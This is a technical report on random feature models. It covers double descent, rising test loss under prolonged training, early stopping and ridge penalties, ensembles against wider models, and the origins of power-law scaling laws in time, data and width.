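As a model grows, its test loss can fall, rise, and then fall again past the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can first fit its training data exactly. This pattern is called double descent. A random feature model reaches the threshold at N = P, since fitting P numbers takes P adjustable weights. Statistics textbooks usually show only the first fall and the rise, as a U-shaped curve, because small models miss part of the target and large ones fit chance patterns in the training data. On this view, the model should be well below the threshold, but large neural networks are often far beyond it and still predict well.

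Mei and Montanari calculated the whole test loss curve for random feature models at the end of training. Earlier calculations had used ordinary linear regression on random inputs, which also has a peak at the threshold, but that peak comes entirely from label noise, and the loss is lowest below the threshold unless one adds special assumptions. Random feature models behave more like neural networks. In one example with a linear target, ReLU neurons, three training examples per input dimension and no label noise, the test loss still diverges at N = P as the ridge penalty shrinks to zero. Above the threshold, the loss falls steadily as features are added and is lowest with infinitely many.

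### Where the peak comes from

The case of equal eigenvalues has a simple formula. Suppose that there is no label noise, that the test loss starts at 1, and that there are fewer training examples than base features. From the DMFT equations, Bordelon and Pehlevan find that the final test loss is

(1 − N/M)/(1 − N/P) for N below P, and

(1 − P/M)/(1 − P/N) for N above P.

The numerator of the first fraction, 1 − N/M, is the share of the target that a model with N features would miss even with unlimited data. If the base features are Gaussian, the missed part is independent of the model's features, so it acts like label noise in the regression. Fitting N weights to P noisy examples then multiplies the noise by 1/(1 − N/P), a standard result for least squares in large systems, which gives the denominator. Above the threshold, N and P exchange roles.

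The table gives the final loss for two examples. The first has equal eigenvalues and P/M = 0.5. The second has eigenvalues proportional to 1/k², the same target weight on every base feature, and P = 100.

| N/P | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal eigenvalues | 1.06 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Eigenvalues 1/k² | 0.15 | 0.059 | 0.093 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.015 |

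Both losses are infinite at N = P. With equal eigenvalues, the loss rises to this peak and then falls, without the initial fall seen in double descent. Each new feature captures only 1/M of the target, and when P is below M, the noise it adds outweighs this gain from the first feature onward. A model with 40% as many features as there are base features has three times the loss of a model that always outputs zero.

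When the eigenvalues are unequal, the test loss does fall at first as features are added. Random features respond most strongly to the directions with large eigenvalues, so the first few features capture a lot of the target. In the second example, N features miss a share of about 1.5/N of the target. Multiplying this by 1/(1 − N/P) gives a U-shaped loss curve with its minimum at N = 50, half the number of training examples. A model with unlimited features has a quarter of the loss at that minimum.

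### Two ways for longer training to do harm

The test loss can also rise during a single training run, for example because of label noise. Suppose the features are unlimited, the eigenvalues are equal, P is larger than M, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². The model eventually learns the whole target, but fitting the noise adds an error of σ²/(P/M − 1), according to Bordelon and Pehlevan's formula. This error equals σ² when P/M is 2 and 10σ² when P/M is 1.1.

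Most of the extra test loss comes from directions along which the training inputs, by chance, vary very little. These directions have small eigenvalues in the sample, but fresh inputs vary as much along them as along any other. Fitting even a little noise along them takes a large weight, which causes large errors on fresh inputs. Gradient flow takes a time of about 1/κ to learn a direction whose eigenvalue in the sample is κ. The smallest such eigenvalue is (1 − √(M/P))², so the slowest direction takes about 12 units of time when P/M is 2 and about 460 when it is 1.1. As P/M approaches 1, the test loss therefore rises more, but later in training.

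The other cause is a mismatch between the two random matrices, which can occur without label noise. In the earlier example, there are two base features, a target c = (1, 0) and a single model feature A = (1, 1). Suppose the model has one training example, on which the base features equal 1 and −2. The correct answer is 1, but the model's feature equals −1, so training moves its weight to −1, which fits the example perfectly. On fresh inputs, the feature is positively correlated with the target, so the weight should have been positive. The error vector moves from (1, 0) to (2, 1), and the test loss rises from 1 to 5 without ever falling. The loss would have fallen to 0.8 with the same training example and unlimited features, or to 0.5 with the same feature and unlimited data.

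Bordelon and Pehlevan show that in a large system with equal eigenvalues and N = P < M, this mismatch makes the test loss grow in proportion to √t, so quadrupling the training time doubles the loss. The loss in their simulations grows at the same rate. Roughly, the density of the combined matrix's eigenvalues near zero is proportional to κ^(−1/2), and a direction with eigenvalue κ adds an error of about 1/κ once the model has learned it. By time t the model has learned the directions with κ above 1/t, and their errors add up to a total proportional to √t. In a finite system, the growth ends once the model has learned the direction with the smallest eigenvalue.

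Bordelon and Pehlevan correctly treat the mismatch as a different mechanism from fitting label noise, because a symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues would make the loss fall steadily. But the two mechanisms have much in common. Both make the test loss much worse only when some eigenvalues are small, and the part of the target that the model cannot represent acts exactly like noise in the formula for the final loss.

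Something similar happens when a model learns polynomials one degree at a time, because the higher degrees act as noise. Bordelon and Pehlevan find that the loss can peak when P is close to the number of polynomials of the current degree, so a learning curve can have several peaks. They also find that each stage has a best time to stop training.

### How training and test loss drift apart

The gap between training and test loss comes from the memory term in the DMFT equations, which grows as gradient flow reuses the same examples. Early in training, the gap as a fraction of the loss is roughly twice the number of directions learned so far, divided by the number of training examples, P. With 10,000 examples and 50 directions learned, the gap is about 1% of the loss. Doubling the number of examples halves this fraction for any target.

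The size of the gap late in training depends on the task, so a small early gap is a poor guide to it. If N is larger than P, the training loss goes to zero and the gap equals the test loss. When the eigenvalues and target follow power laws and the number of features is unlimited, Bordelon and Pehlevan find that the final test loss is roughly proportional to P^(−(a−1)). With a − 1 = 0.15, the value that Bordelon and colleagues measured for the image task described earlier, doubling the data shrinks the final gap by only 10%. With a = 2, it halves the gap.

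### The peak takes a long time to appear

Small eigenvalues both cause the peak and delay it, so the peak may not appear in practice. Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *The Slow Deterioration of the Generalization Error of the Random Feature Model*, trained ReLU random feature models on 500 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1. The fully trained models had a large peak in test error at N = 500. After a million steps of gradient descent, the peak was only a small bump, and it became clear only after about 100 million steps. In a second experiment with 10-dimensional inputs and N = P = 500, the test error stayed low from t = 10 to about t = 1,000,000 and did not reach its final value until after t = 1,000,000,000.

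The final error also depended strongly on how close the number of features N was to the number of examples P. With half or twice as many features as examples, the final error was only a few times the lowest error of the run. Across all the model sizes tested, larger final errors took longer to develop.

Ma and colleagues also proved that the root-mean-square test error can grow no faster than √t. By time t, a direction with eigenvalue κ has contributed at most a constant multiple of (1 − e^(−κt))/√κ to the learned function. This ratio is small for large κ because of the denominator and for small κ because learning has barely begun, and it never exceeds √t. The bound allows the squared loss to grow in proportion to t, but Bordelon and Pehlevan find that it grows only as √t when N = P.

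Under stronger assumptions, including a target that is the kernel's first eigenfunction, Ma and colleagues proved that the error stays low for a period at least proportional to P^(1/4), which is less than 5 for 500 examples. The experiments are much more encouraging than the theorem, but they used easy targets and no added label noise.

Bodin and Macris plotted the test error against training time and model size. Their formulas for a noisy linear target, with three examples per input dimension, give the usual double descent at very late times. Between t = 1 and t = 10, however, the error around N = P is lower than at the end of training, and it dips before the peak starts to grow.

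They found a similar order of events in triple descent, in which the test error peaks twice as the number of examples P increases, once at P = D, where D is the input dimension, and again at P = N. Both peaks are visible only if the activation function is nearly linear. The peak at P = D appears earlier in training, probably because it comes from fitting the linear part of the features, which is large and has large eigenvalues. The peak at P = N comes from the small nonlinear part, which takes longer to fit.

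Two of Bodin and Macris's curves have several stages, even with the model size and dataset fixed. When N is far larger than P, the test error falls to a plateau, stays there long after the training error has leveled off, and then falls to a second plateau. They compare this to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to predict well long after fitting its training data, though they say the resemblance is incomplete. When N = 2P, with substantial label noise and a small ridge penalty, the test error falls, rises into a long bump, and falls again. Nakkiran and colleagues had seen a similar double descent over training time in a deep network trained to classify small images.

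The late falls in this model occur because Bodin and Macris start the outer weights at random values. If there are more weights than examples, the data leave many combinations of weights undetermined, and only the ridge penalty can remove the random starting values of those combinations. The time this takes is inversely proportional to the penalty, so a small penalty causes a long delay. A model whose outer weights all start at zero has no such random values to remove.

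### Stopping early

Early stopping ends training before the noise raises the test loss much. Kramp and colleagues calculated the best time to stop under noisy Langevin training. They assumed power-law eigenvalues and target weights of the same typical size on every base feature, which means a = b and s = 1 − 1/b in this report's notation.

If the training noise is strong, the test loss is approximately the sum of two power laws. The part of the target that the model has not yet learned falls as t^(−s), and the accumulated noise grows as t^(1−s). At temperature T, their sum is smallest at

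t* = s/(2T),

where the loss is proportional to (T/P)^s. With b = 1.5, for example, s is 1/3. Halving the temperature then doubles the best training time and lowers the best loss by about 21%.

The best stopping time does not depend on the number of examples or features, which surprised Kramp and colleagues. This is partly due to their unit of time. They sum the training loss over the examples, while the equations here average it, so t* is P times as long in the units used here. In these units, more data do allow longer training at a given temperature.

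In simulations with 100 features and 100 examples, the best stopping time grew with 1/T about as predicted. The formula for the loss at that time was less accurate because finite-size corrections are large. Langevin noise is new at every moment and keeps accumulating, whereas label errors are fixed and the model can fit them only once. Kramp and colleagues extend their equations to label noise, but the simple formula for t* does not cover it.

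How much the stopping time matters therefore depends on the noise. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, it hardly mattered over several orders of magnitude of training time. With strong training noise, the test loss starts rising soon after its minimum.

### Adding a ridge penalty

A ridge penalty acts directly on the cause of the peak by limiting the weights along directions with small eigenvalues. Mei and Montanari found that the peak at N = P shrinks as the penalty grows. If one chooses the best penalty for each model size, the peak disappears and adding features always lowers the test loss, so double descent in this model results from too little regularisation.

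But a positive penalty does not always help. Mei and Montanari studied very wide models with ten examples per input dimension, counting the nonlinear part of the target as part of the noise. The best penalty was zero when the signal was five times as strong as the noise, but positive when it was a tenth as strong.

A ridge penalty can be unnecessary because the features already have the same effect. In a very wide model, the noise-like nonlinear part of each neuron's output adds a constant to the diagonal of the matrix of kernel values between training examples, just as a ridge penalty does. If this built-in penalty is already strong enough for the amount of noise in the data, adding a ridge penalty only makes the model miss more of the target.

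Weight decay does not fully replace early stopping. Kramp and colleagues found that, under strong Langevin noise, more weight decay greatly reduces the late rise in test loss but has little effect on the height or timing of the minimum. This is because weight decay mainly affects the slow directions, which matter little when the loss reaches its minimum.

### Using fresh examples at every step

One-pass SGD never reuses an example, which removes both causes of rising test loss described above. The model doesn't train on any label error long enough to fit it, and no fixed sample can conflict with the fixed features. With large batches and small steps, one-pass SGD becomes gradient descent on the test loss, so the test loss can only fall. Small batches still add noise to the updates.

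In *On the Double Descent of Random Features Models Trained with SGD*, Liu, Suykens and Cevher (2021) derived upper bounds on the test loss when each step uses one example and the weights are averaged over all steps. The bounds hold for a broad class of data, not only Gaussian or spherical inputs. With a constant step size, the error left over from the starting point is at most proportional to 1/P. The error from label noise is at most proportional to N/P when N is below P, and to about 1 + P/N when N is above it. As N grows, this second bound rises and then falls, as in double descent, but it stays finite at N = P, where full training on a fixed noisy dataset would make the loss diverge.

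These are only upper bounds, so they do not prove that the actual loss has a peak. They also measure the loss relative to the best function the model can represent, which leaves out the part of the target that the model cannot represent. That part produces the peak in the noiseless examples above.

In an experiment on 600 images of the digits 3 and 7, Liu and colleagues found a peak at the threshold with SGD, and slightly higher errors than for the fully trained solution. But because they made only one pass through the data, they started SGD close to the fully trained solution, with some noise added, so the peak may come largely from the starting point. A single pass over 600 examples from zero weights would be much shorter than the training times at which Ma and colleagues saw the test error get worse.

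## Why do wider models learn faster, and why can averaging narrow ones not replace them?

On average, a random feature model with more features learns every direction of the target faster and eventually learns more of it. Part of a narrow model's disadvantage comes from the random draw of its features, and averaging the predictions of many narrow models removes that part. The rest comes from having few features, and averaging can't remove it because all the narrow models share it.

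### A small delay at first

In the DMFT equations, the number of features N affects learning through the response function R_3, which equals 1 for an infinitely wide model. Early in training, R_3 is below 1 by roughly the number of directions learned so far divided by N. A model with 1,000 features that has learned 10 directions therefore learns about 1% more slowly than an infinitely wide one.

The delay comes from interference between directions. Each random feature mixes all the base features, so a weight change that reduces the error along one direction adds small random errors along the others. When gradient flow corrects those errors, it partly undoes the progress along the first direction, because both steps involve the same random entries of A. The squares of these entries have a positive average, so an effect of order 1/N remains.

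If all eigenvalues equal 1, data are unlimited, and the width N is well above the number of base features M, the loss is approximately e^(−2t)(1 + 2t²M/N). At t = 1, it is 0.135 for an infinitely wide model, 0.162 for N = 10M and 0.149 for N = 20M, so doubling the width halves the excess over the infinite-width loss. Bordelon and colleagues show that the first correction for finite width is proportional to 1/N for any eigenvalues and any target, which affect only the size of the correction.

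### A task-dependent power later

The 1/N rule fails once the model has learned about N directions. If λ_k = 1/k², a model with 100 features reaches that point at about t = 10,000. After that, R_3 is close to zero, and the model learns little more. With unlimited data, its final loss is roughly the target's power beyond the N-th direction, which for hard tasks is proportional to N^(−(a−1)).

Bordelon and colleagues saw both rules in simulations with a = 1.5 and b = 1.25. Early in training, doubling N halved the gap to the infinitely wide model. By the end of training, the loss scaled as N^(−0.5), so doubling N lowered it by only about 29%.

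The late rule applies when model size limits performance. If a model has far more features (N) than training examples (P), its final loss exceeds that of an infinitely wide model by a fraction of about P/N, so the gap is again proportional to 1/N.

### What averaging removes

The earlier example with two base features and unlimited data shows why averaging has a limit. The target is (1, 0), but the model with the single feature A = (1, 1) learned a weight of ½ on each base feature, which left a loss of ½. A model with A = (1, −1) learns weights of ½ and −½. Averaging the two models' predictions cancels the second weight and lowers the loss to ¼, but the first weight is still ½ instead of 1. A single model with both features learns the target completely by giving each feature a weight of ½. The separate models also give their features a weight of ½, but averaging then halves it to ¼.

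Ensembling averages models with different random features and the same training data, while bagging averages models trained on different datasets. People usually make these datasets by resampling a single one, but the theory assumes they are independent. Bias is the loss that remains after averaging over infinitely many draws of both features and data, and variance is the rest of a single model's loss.

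Without label noise, the bias at time t is

Σ_k λ_k c_k² H_k(t)².

H_k(t) depends on N and P, but it is already an average over random draws, so adding more draws does not change it. Bordelon and Pehlevan make the same point using the DMFT equations, where averaging models changes the correlation functions but not the response functions.

If we train E models with different features on each of Q datasets and average all the predictions, the loss becomes

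bias + V_A/E + V_Ψ/Q + V_AΨ/(EQ).

V_A is the variance due to the features alone, V_Ψ is the variance due to the data alone, and V_AΨ comes from particular combinations of the two. *Double Trouble in Double Descent* (d'Ascoli, Refinetti, Biroli and Krzakala, 2020) and *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Adlam and Pennington, 2020) give finer decompositions of this kind. Bordelon and colleagues extend the analysis to the whole of training and recover the earlier results at its end.

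The table gives final losses for equal eigenvalues, no label noise and P/M = 0.5. The infinite ensemble uses a single dataset.

| N/P | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.06 | 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 1 | 0.5 |
| Infinite ensemble | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ensembling removes the peak at N = P. Above N = P, an infinite ensemble does as well as an infinitely wide model, because the amount of data limits both. Below N = P, the ensemble does worse, because each of its models has too few features. Adding bagging would lower the loss to 0.25 for any N of at least P, but no further, because each model learns on average only half of every target weight.

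### What an infinite ensemble is worth

With unlimited data, ensembling can at most remove the variance from the final loss. The final loss of one model is Σ_k λ_k c_k² δ/(λ_k + δ), where δ is the equivalent ridge penalty, which here depends only on N and the eigenvalues. The bias has the same form, but with the fraction δ/(λ_k + δ) squared. Subtracting the bias from the loss gives the variance, which equals δ times the derivative of the loss with respect to δ. For a hard task with power-law eigenvalues and target, the loss is proportional to δ^s, where s is the time exponent, so variance makes up a fraction s of the loss.

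Even an infinite ensemble therefore removes only a fraction s of the final loss. With eigenvalues 1/k² and equal target weights, s is ½, and infinitely many models with N features do as well as one model with 2N features. For the image task described earlier, s is about 0.075, so ensembling could lower the loss by at most about 7.5%. A single model about 1.7 times as large would achieve the same reduction.

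On easy tasks, however, variance comes to make up nearly all of the final loss as N grows, so ensembling removes much more of that loss. A single model of the same total size still does better, because the variance falls faster than 1/N.

### One large model or several small ones

Training E models with N features each for a time t takes about as much compute as training one model with EN features for the same time. For unlimited data, Bordelon and colleagues write the loss of an ensemble as a bias plus a variance term with NE in its denominator. At fixed compute and training time, NE is fixed, so merging the small models into a large one keeps the benefit of averaging and lowers the bias. The argument requires that neither the bias nor the numerator of the variance term grows with N.

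That condition can fail when a model reuses a limited dataset. In the setting of the table, one model with N = 2P has a loss of 1. Four models with N = P/2 have the same total number of features, and their average has a loss of 0.86.

A ridge penalty restores the advantage of the single model. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) proved in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* that if a fixed number of features is divided among models and the penalty is tuned for each arrangement, the loss is lowest with one model. The proof covers any eigenvalues and any target, but relies on the usual large-system formula for the loss. But when every member has more features than there are examples, the loss depends mainly on the total number of features, so an ensemble comes close. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) also found that ensembles and single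 models perform similarly at equal parameter counts, both for random feature models and for neural networks.

Ruben and colleagues tested ReLU random feature models on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Adding features or data usually helped more than averaging more models, so bias appears to be the larger part of the error on this task.

### Real networks trained on fresh data

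Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test on real networks in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained image networks and transformers (the architecture behind language models) at many widths, mostly without repeating data. Early in training, wide networks had nearly identical loss curves and made nearly the same predictions on individual inputs. On CIFAR-5M, a set of about five million small images, a width of 128 was enough for this agreement to last through the whole dataset. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a width of about 4,000 was needed for it to last through one pass.

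Narrower networks fell behind later in training. Averaging several of them helped, but their bias was much larger than their variance, and a single wide network beat an ensemble of narrow ones. The gap was larger on harder tasks, as expected if s is smaller for those tasks. Late in training, the loss on ImageNet and WikiText-103 approached its limit as a power of width. The exponents differed between the two tasks and were far from 1.

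The agreement with a frozen model is encouraging because these networks learned features, but their bias may have a different cause. In the random feature model, the average of AᵀA/N is the identity matrix at every width, so narrow and wide models have the same average kernel, and the bias comes entirely from interference. Vyas and colleagues also studied small three-layer networks in the lazy regime and found that the average kernel changes with width. Its eigenvalues stay about the same, but in narrow networks more of the target lies along directions that are learned slowly. This change alone was enough to predict the loss curves of their ensembles. The random projection therefore reproduces the bias but not what seems to be its main cause in those networks.

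The advantage of width also depends on how the weights and learning rates scale with width. Vyas and colleagues mostly used a scaling that keeps the amount of feature learning the same at every width. With the scaling that leads to the NTK, wider networks trained more slowly on CIFAR-10 because they learned features less.

A later study casts some doubt on the 1/N rule. Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, widened networks while keeping a small image dataset fixed. The random feature model predicts an exponent of 1 in this case, but they measured about 0.5 on three datasets and could not reproduce the 1 that Bahri and colleagues had reported. They suggest that different learning rates and starting weights might explain the discrepancy.

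### Repeated data can favour ensembles

Bordelon and colleagues trained transformers of different widths on WikiText. Wider models always did better when trained on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) without repetition. When the models had to reuse a sample of 5 million tokens, the wider ones did not always do better, because they could overfit.

Vyas and colleagues also trained networks on 50,000 images, half of which had noisy labels. After repeated passes over the images, some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones. Another theorem by Ruben and colleagues shows that this cannot happen in a random feature model with the best ridge penalty.

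Language models provide a clear exception to the rule that one large model is best. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained transformers repeatedly on up to 100 million tokens of web text. The loss on held-out text was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes and then rose. At equal compute, an ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model twice as wide. This means the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct next token was about 17% higher for the ensemble.

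Random feature theory explains how ensembling can help. When N = P and there is no label noise, the √t growth in a single model's loss comes entirely from variance. Averaging E models divides this growth by E, while the error that all the models share stays bounded, so a larger ensemble can often train longer before its loss starts to rise. If all target weights are equal, the best stopping time grows as E^(2/3), so an ensemble with eight times as many models can train about four times as long. When the target's power is more concentrated in the slow directions (a < b), the best stopping time stops growing with E, and additional compute should go into more models. These rules apply to models of fixed size N = P, so they do not determine when an ensemble beats a larger model.

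Experiments with language models suggest that ensembles keep an advantage over a well-regularised single model, although the theorem of Ruben and colleagues suggests that better regularisation might let the single model catch up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared ensembles with a single-model recipe that already used stronger regularisation. It extrapolated to unlimited models and parameters, and estimated that the single-model recipe would need more than twice as much data to reach the same loss as the ensemble. An actual ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, trained on 200 million tokens, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), Baron, Berman and colleagues adjusted weight decay to model size and training length and still obtained steady gains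 from ensembling.

In a random feature model, ensembling gives no gain in the limit of unlimited parameters, because infinitely wide models trained on the same data all make the same predictions. Language models differ from this theory in their loss function and in how weight decay affects them. They also learn features, and separately trained networks may learn different ones.

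## Why does the loss fall as a power law in time, data and model size?

A random feature model learns the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues best. Roughly, at any moment it has learned the first k* eigenfunctions and none of the others, so its test loss is the sum of the target's squared coefficients on the rest. If that sum falls as a power law in k*, the loss does too. Training time, data and model size each limit k*, and the lowest limit determines its value.

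### One cutoff, three laws

Let the eigenvalues λ_k be proportional to k^(−b) and the target's power λ_k c_k² be proportional to k^(−a). Adding up the power beyond the cutoff gives

loss ≈ Σ_{k>k*} λ_k c_k² ∝ k*^(−(a−1)).

What remains is to find out how k* grows with each resource.

With unlimited features and data, the error along direction k shrinks as e^(−λ_k t), so the model takes a time of about 1/λ_k, which is proportional to k^b, to learn that direction. By time t it has learned about k* = t^(1/b) directions, and the loss is proportional to t^(−s), where s = (a−1)/b. This estimate uses a sharp cutoff, treating directions up to k* as fully learned and the rest as not learned at all. Learning is actually gradual, and 37% of the error along direction k* remains at time t, but this changes only the constant in front of the power law. If λ_k = k^(−b) and λ_k c_k² = k^(−a), the exact loss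 at late times is Γ(s)(2t)^(−s)/b, where Γ is the gamma function. For a = 1.5 and b = 1.25 this is about 1.3 t^(−0.4), while the sharp cutoff gives 2 t^(−0.4).

If training runs to the end with N features and unlimited data, the learned fractions λ_k/(λ_k + δ) add up to N. We take k* to be the direction that the model half learns, and power-law eigenvalues then give k* ≈ N (b/π) sin(π/b). With 100 features, this is the 64th direction if b = 2, as in the earlier example, but only the 23rd if b = 1.25, because a slowly falling spectrum spreads the features over many more directions. In both cases k* is proportional to N, and the loss is proportional to N^(−(a−1)). With unlimited features and P examples, the fractions add up to P, and the same argument gives a loss proportional to P^(−(a−1)).

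Time has its own exponent because its effect depends on how fast each direction is learned. One more feature or example raises the sum of the learned fractions by one, whatever the eigenvalues are. With more time, the model learns further directions at rates set by their eigenvalues, and each new direction is slower to learn than the last. Since b must be above 1 for the eigenvalues to have a finite sum, the exponent for time is always smaller than a − 1.

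This argument comes from Bordelon and colleagues. For a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, the case they simulated, it predicts the following.

| Bottleneck | Growth of k* | Loss | Effect of doubling the resource | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | t^0.8 | t^(−0.4) | 24% lower | 5.7 times |
| Data | P | P^(−0.5) | 29% lower | 4 times |
| Model size | N | N^(−0.5) | 29% lower | 4 times |

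The simulations confirm the power laws for time, data and model size. In another simulation, with P = 128, larger models trained faster, but the data determined the level at which their test loss settled.

On very easy tasks, the target has so little power in its tail that another error dominates. Even a fully trained model misses a fraction of about δ/λ_1 of the first direction. With limited data, δ is proportional to P^(−b), so this squared error is proportional to P^(−2b). Bordelon and colleagues therefore give the exponent as min(a − 1, 2b) for both data and model size, and note that the 2b limit rarely applies to natural data.

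For model size, however, that cap seems too high because it leaves out the variance from the random draw of the features. On an easy task, the first few terms dominate the earlier formula for a single model's final loss, Σ_k λ_k c_k² δ/(λ_k + δ), so the loss is proportional to δ and hence to N^(−b). *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) derives rates for ridge regression that also imply this lower cap. On hard tasks, N and P still share the exponent a − 1.

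### Two kinds of power law

The law for data came first. Bordelon and colleagues credit it to two 2020 papers on fully trained kernel methods, one by Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan and one by Spigler, Geiger and Wyart. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to both data and model size, and distinguished two kinds of scaling that are easy to confuse.

In the resolution-limited regime, one resource is effectively unlimited and the loss falls as the other grows. The k* argument applies here, and the exponent depends on the task. In the variance-limited regime, the growing resource is already plentiful, and the loss approaches a floor set by the fixed one. Its distance from that floor shrinks with exponent 1 on every task. Bahri and colleagues derive this exponent from weak assumptions. If the trained model approaches a smooth limit as the dataset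 grows, with random fluctuations whose variance is proportional to 1/P, the loss differs from its limit by an amount proportional to 1/P. The same reasoning applies to the number of features, or to the width of a deep network.

We therefore learn almost nothing about the task from measuring an exponent of 1. Bahri and colleagues observed both kinds of scaling, for data and for model size, in deep networks and in random ReLU feature models trained on images of handwritten digits.

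They also proposed a geometric reason for the task-dependent exponents. Suppose the inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension d within the much larger input space. The distance from a new input to the nearest training example is proportional to P^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. If the loss grows as the n-th power of this distance, it is proportional to P^(−n/d). They expect n to be at least 4 for a model that approximates the target well with linear pieces. With n = 4 and d = 20, for example, the exponent is 0.2.

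The kernel version of the argument relies on a theorem of Weyl that bounds the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel on a d-dimensional surface. Typical kernels come close to the bound, so their spectra are power laws and the loss exponent is proportional to 1/d. When Bahri and colleagues generated the targets with another network, the measured exponents for dataset size were close to 4/d. The relationship was less clear on standard image datasets, so the geometric account is less secure than the k* argument, which takes the spectrum as given.

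### Where power-law spectra come from

Natural data have power-law spectra before they enter a model. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, computed the covariance eigenvalues of CIFAR-10 images and of word embeddings for Wikipedia text. From about the tenth eigenvalue on, both spectra followed a power law for a few orders of magnitude. Neither had a gap that would justify keeping a few important directions and discarding the rest as noise, so a model can always gain a little by learning one more direction.

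A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so its covariance has only 3,072 eigenvalues. A linear map to more features can't add nonzero eigenvalues, but a random ReLU layer can. On 15,000 images, Maloney and colleagues found that adding ReLU features extended the spectrum's power law well beyond the 3,072nd eigenvalue, with a slightly smaller exponent.

Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, proved that a random nonlinear layer preserves the exponent under certain conditions. The inputs are Gaussian with eigenvalues proportional to k^(−b), where b is above 1, the inner weights are random Gaussian numbers, and the activation function is a polynomial of degree p. With high probability, the k-th eigenvalue of the features' covariance is then of order

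(log^(p−1)(k + 1)/k)^b,

for nearly all k up to N. Close to N, the theorem still gives k^(−b), but only up to larger powers of the logarithm.

The logarithm comes from counting pairs of inputs. A quadratic activation function creates features from products of two inputs, and the product of inputs i and j has a variance proportional to (ij)^(−b). The number of pairs with ij below X grows as X log X, so the k-th largest variance belongs to a pair with ij of about k/log k. The spectrum also gets longer because a few inputs have many products. The theorem requires only slightly more than N^(1/p) input dimensions, which is a little over 100 for a cubic activation function and a million features.

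The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, because ReLU isn't a polynomial. In Paquette and colleagues' experiments, the largest eigenvalues of the ReLU spectrum still decayed with the same exponent as those of the inputs, and CIFAR-10 images gave nearly the same ReLU spectrum as Gaussian data with the same covariance. Extending the proof to non-polynomial functions is an open problem, because each degree in their polynomial expansion adds its own logarithm.

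The logarithms affect measurements of b. For inputs with b = 1.31, the theoretical spectra of quadratic and cubic features had fitted slopes between 1.06 and 1.17 over the 11th to the 200th eigenvalue. Using a fitted value of 1.1 for b in (a − 1)/b would overestimate the time exponent by about 19%. The theorem also does not give a, which depends on how the target aligns with the new eigenfunctions.

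### What happens when the power law ends

Maloney and colleagues built a model in which the data's power law stops at a known place. Their inputs have M independent directions, and the target depends on all of them with weights of the same typical size, so that a = b. As long as both N and P are far below M, and with the best ridge penalty, simulated losses are close to a constant times

(1/N + 1/P)^(a−1).

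The power law in the measured feature spectrum extends only as far as the smaller of N and P. If one of them stays fixed, the spectrum eventually stops lengthening and the loss plateaus. With a = 2 and N = 1,000, going from 1,000 examples to infinitely many only halves the loss. Raising N and P together avoids the plateau, because each additional example can make another direction measurable, which the model needs another feature to represent.

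Once N and P both exceed M, there are no more directions to learn. Without label noise, and with enough features, the loss drops to zero as P approaches M. With noise, it falls as 1/P from then on, whatever the spectrum. This is faster than the earlier decay if a − 1 is below 1, and slower if it is above 1. Maloney and colleagues suggest looking for such a change of exponent in language models, as a sign that the models have learned all the structure in their data.

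The loss can also level off while the power law in the spectrum continues. In another simulation, Maloney and colleagues gave the model only some random combinations of the M underlying directions as inputs, then passed these through a much wider random ReLU layer. The layer extended the power law in the spectrum as before, but the test loss stopped improving once P exceeded the number of inputs. The projection had destroyed information about the target, and the new nonlinear eigenfunctions were unrelated to the missing information.

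In contrast, with images of handwritten sevens and nines, the loss kept falling as a power law beyond 784 examples, the number of pixels in each image, up to the roughly 12,000 available. So natural inputs seem to retain the structure the model relies on, and their nonlinear features seem useful for the task. A long power-law spectrum is not enough on its own to produce this scaling, and the simple data model does not explain why the nonlinear features of real images are useful.

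### Groups of equal eigenvalues

The shape of the learning curve depends on the whole spectrum. When all the eigenvalues are equal and features are unlimited, for instance, the loss falls exponentially with time and linearly with the amount of data, and neither is a power law.

If the eigenvalues come in well-separated groups, learning proceeds in stages. This happens with the inner-product kernels described earlier, for which all polynomials of the same degree have the same eigenvalue. With 100 input dimensions, the eigenvalues are roughly 1/100 for linear functions, 1/10,000 for quadratic ones and 1/1,000,000 for cubic ones. Suppose that 50% of the target's power is linear, 30% quadratic and 20% cubic. With unlimited features and data, the test loss starts at 1 and takes these values:

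| Time t | 10 | 300 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The model learns the linear part by about t = 300, then makes little progress until it starts learning the quadratic part. More data also helps in stages, because learning each degree takes about as many examples as there are polynomials of that degree.

A loss curve that falls in many small steps looks like a power law. If each group contains twice as many directions as the one before it, and the eigenvalues and the target's power follow the usual exponents from group to group, then each stage lowers the loss by a factor of 2^(a−1), or 29% for a = 1.5. On a logarithmic plot, such steps would be hard to tell from a straight line. Some other theories of scaling laws assume that models acquire discrete skills one after another, and a smooth curve alone can't rule out this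 assumption.

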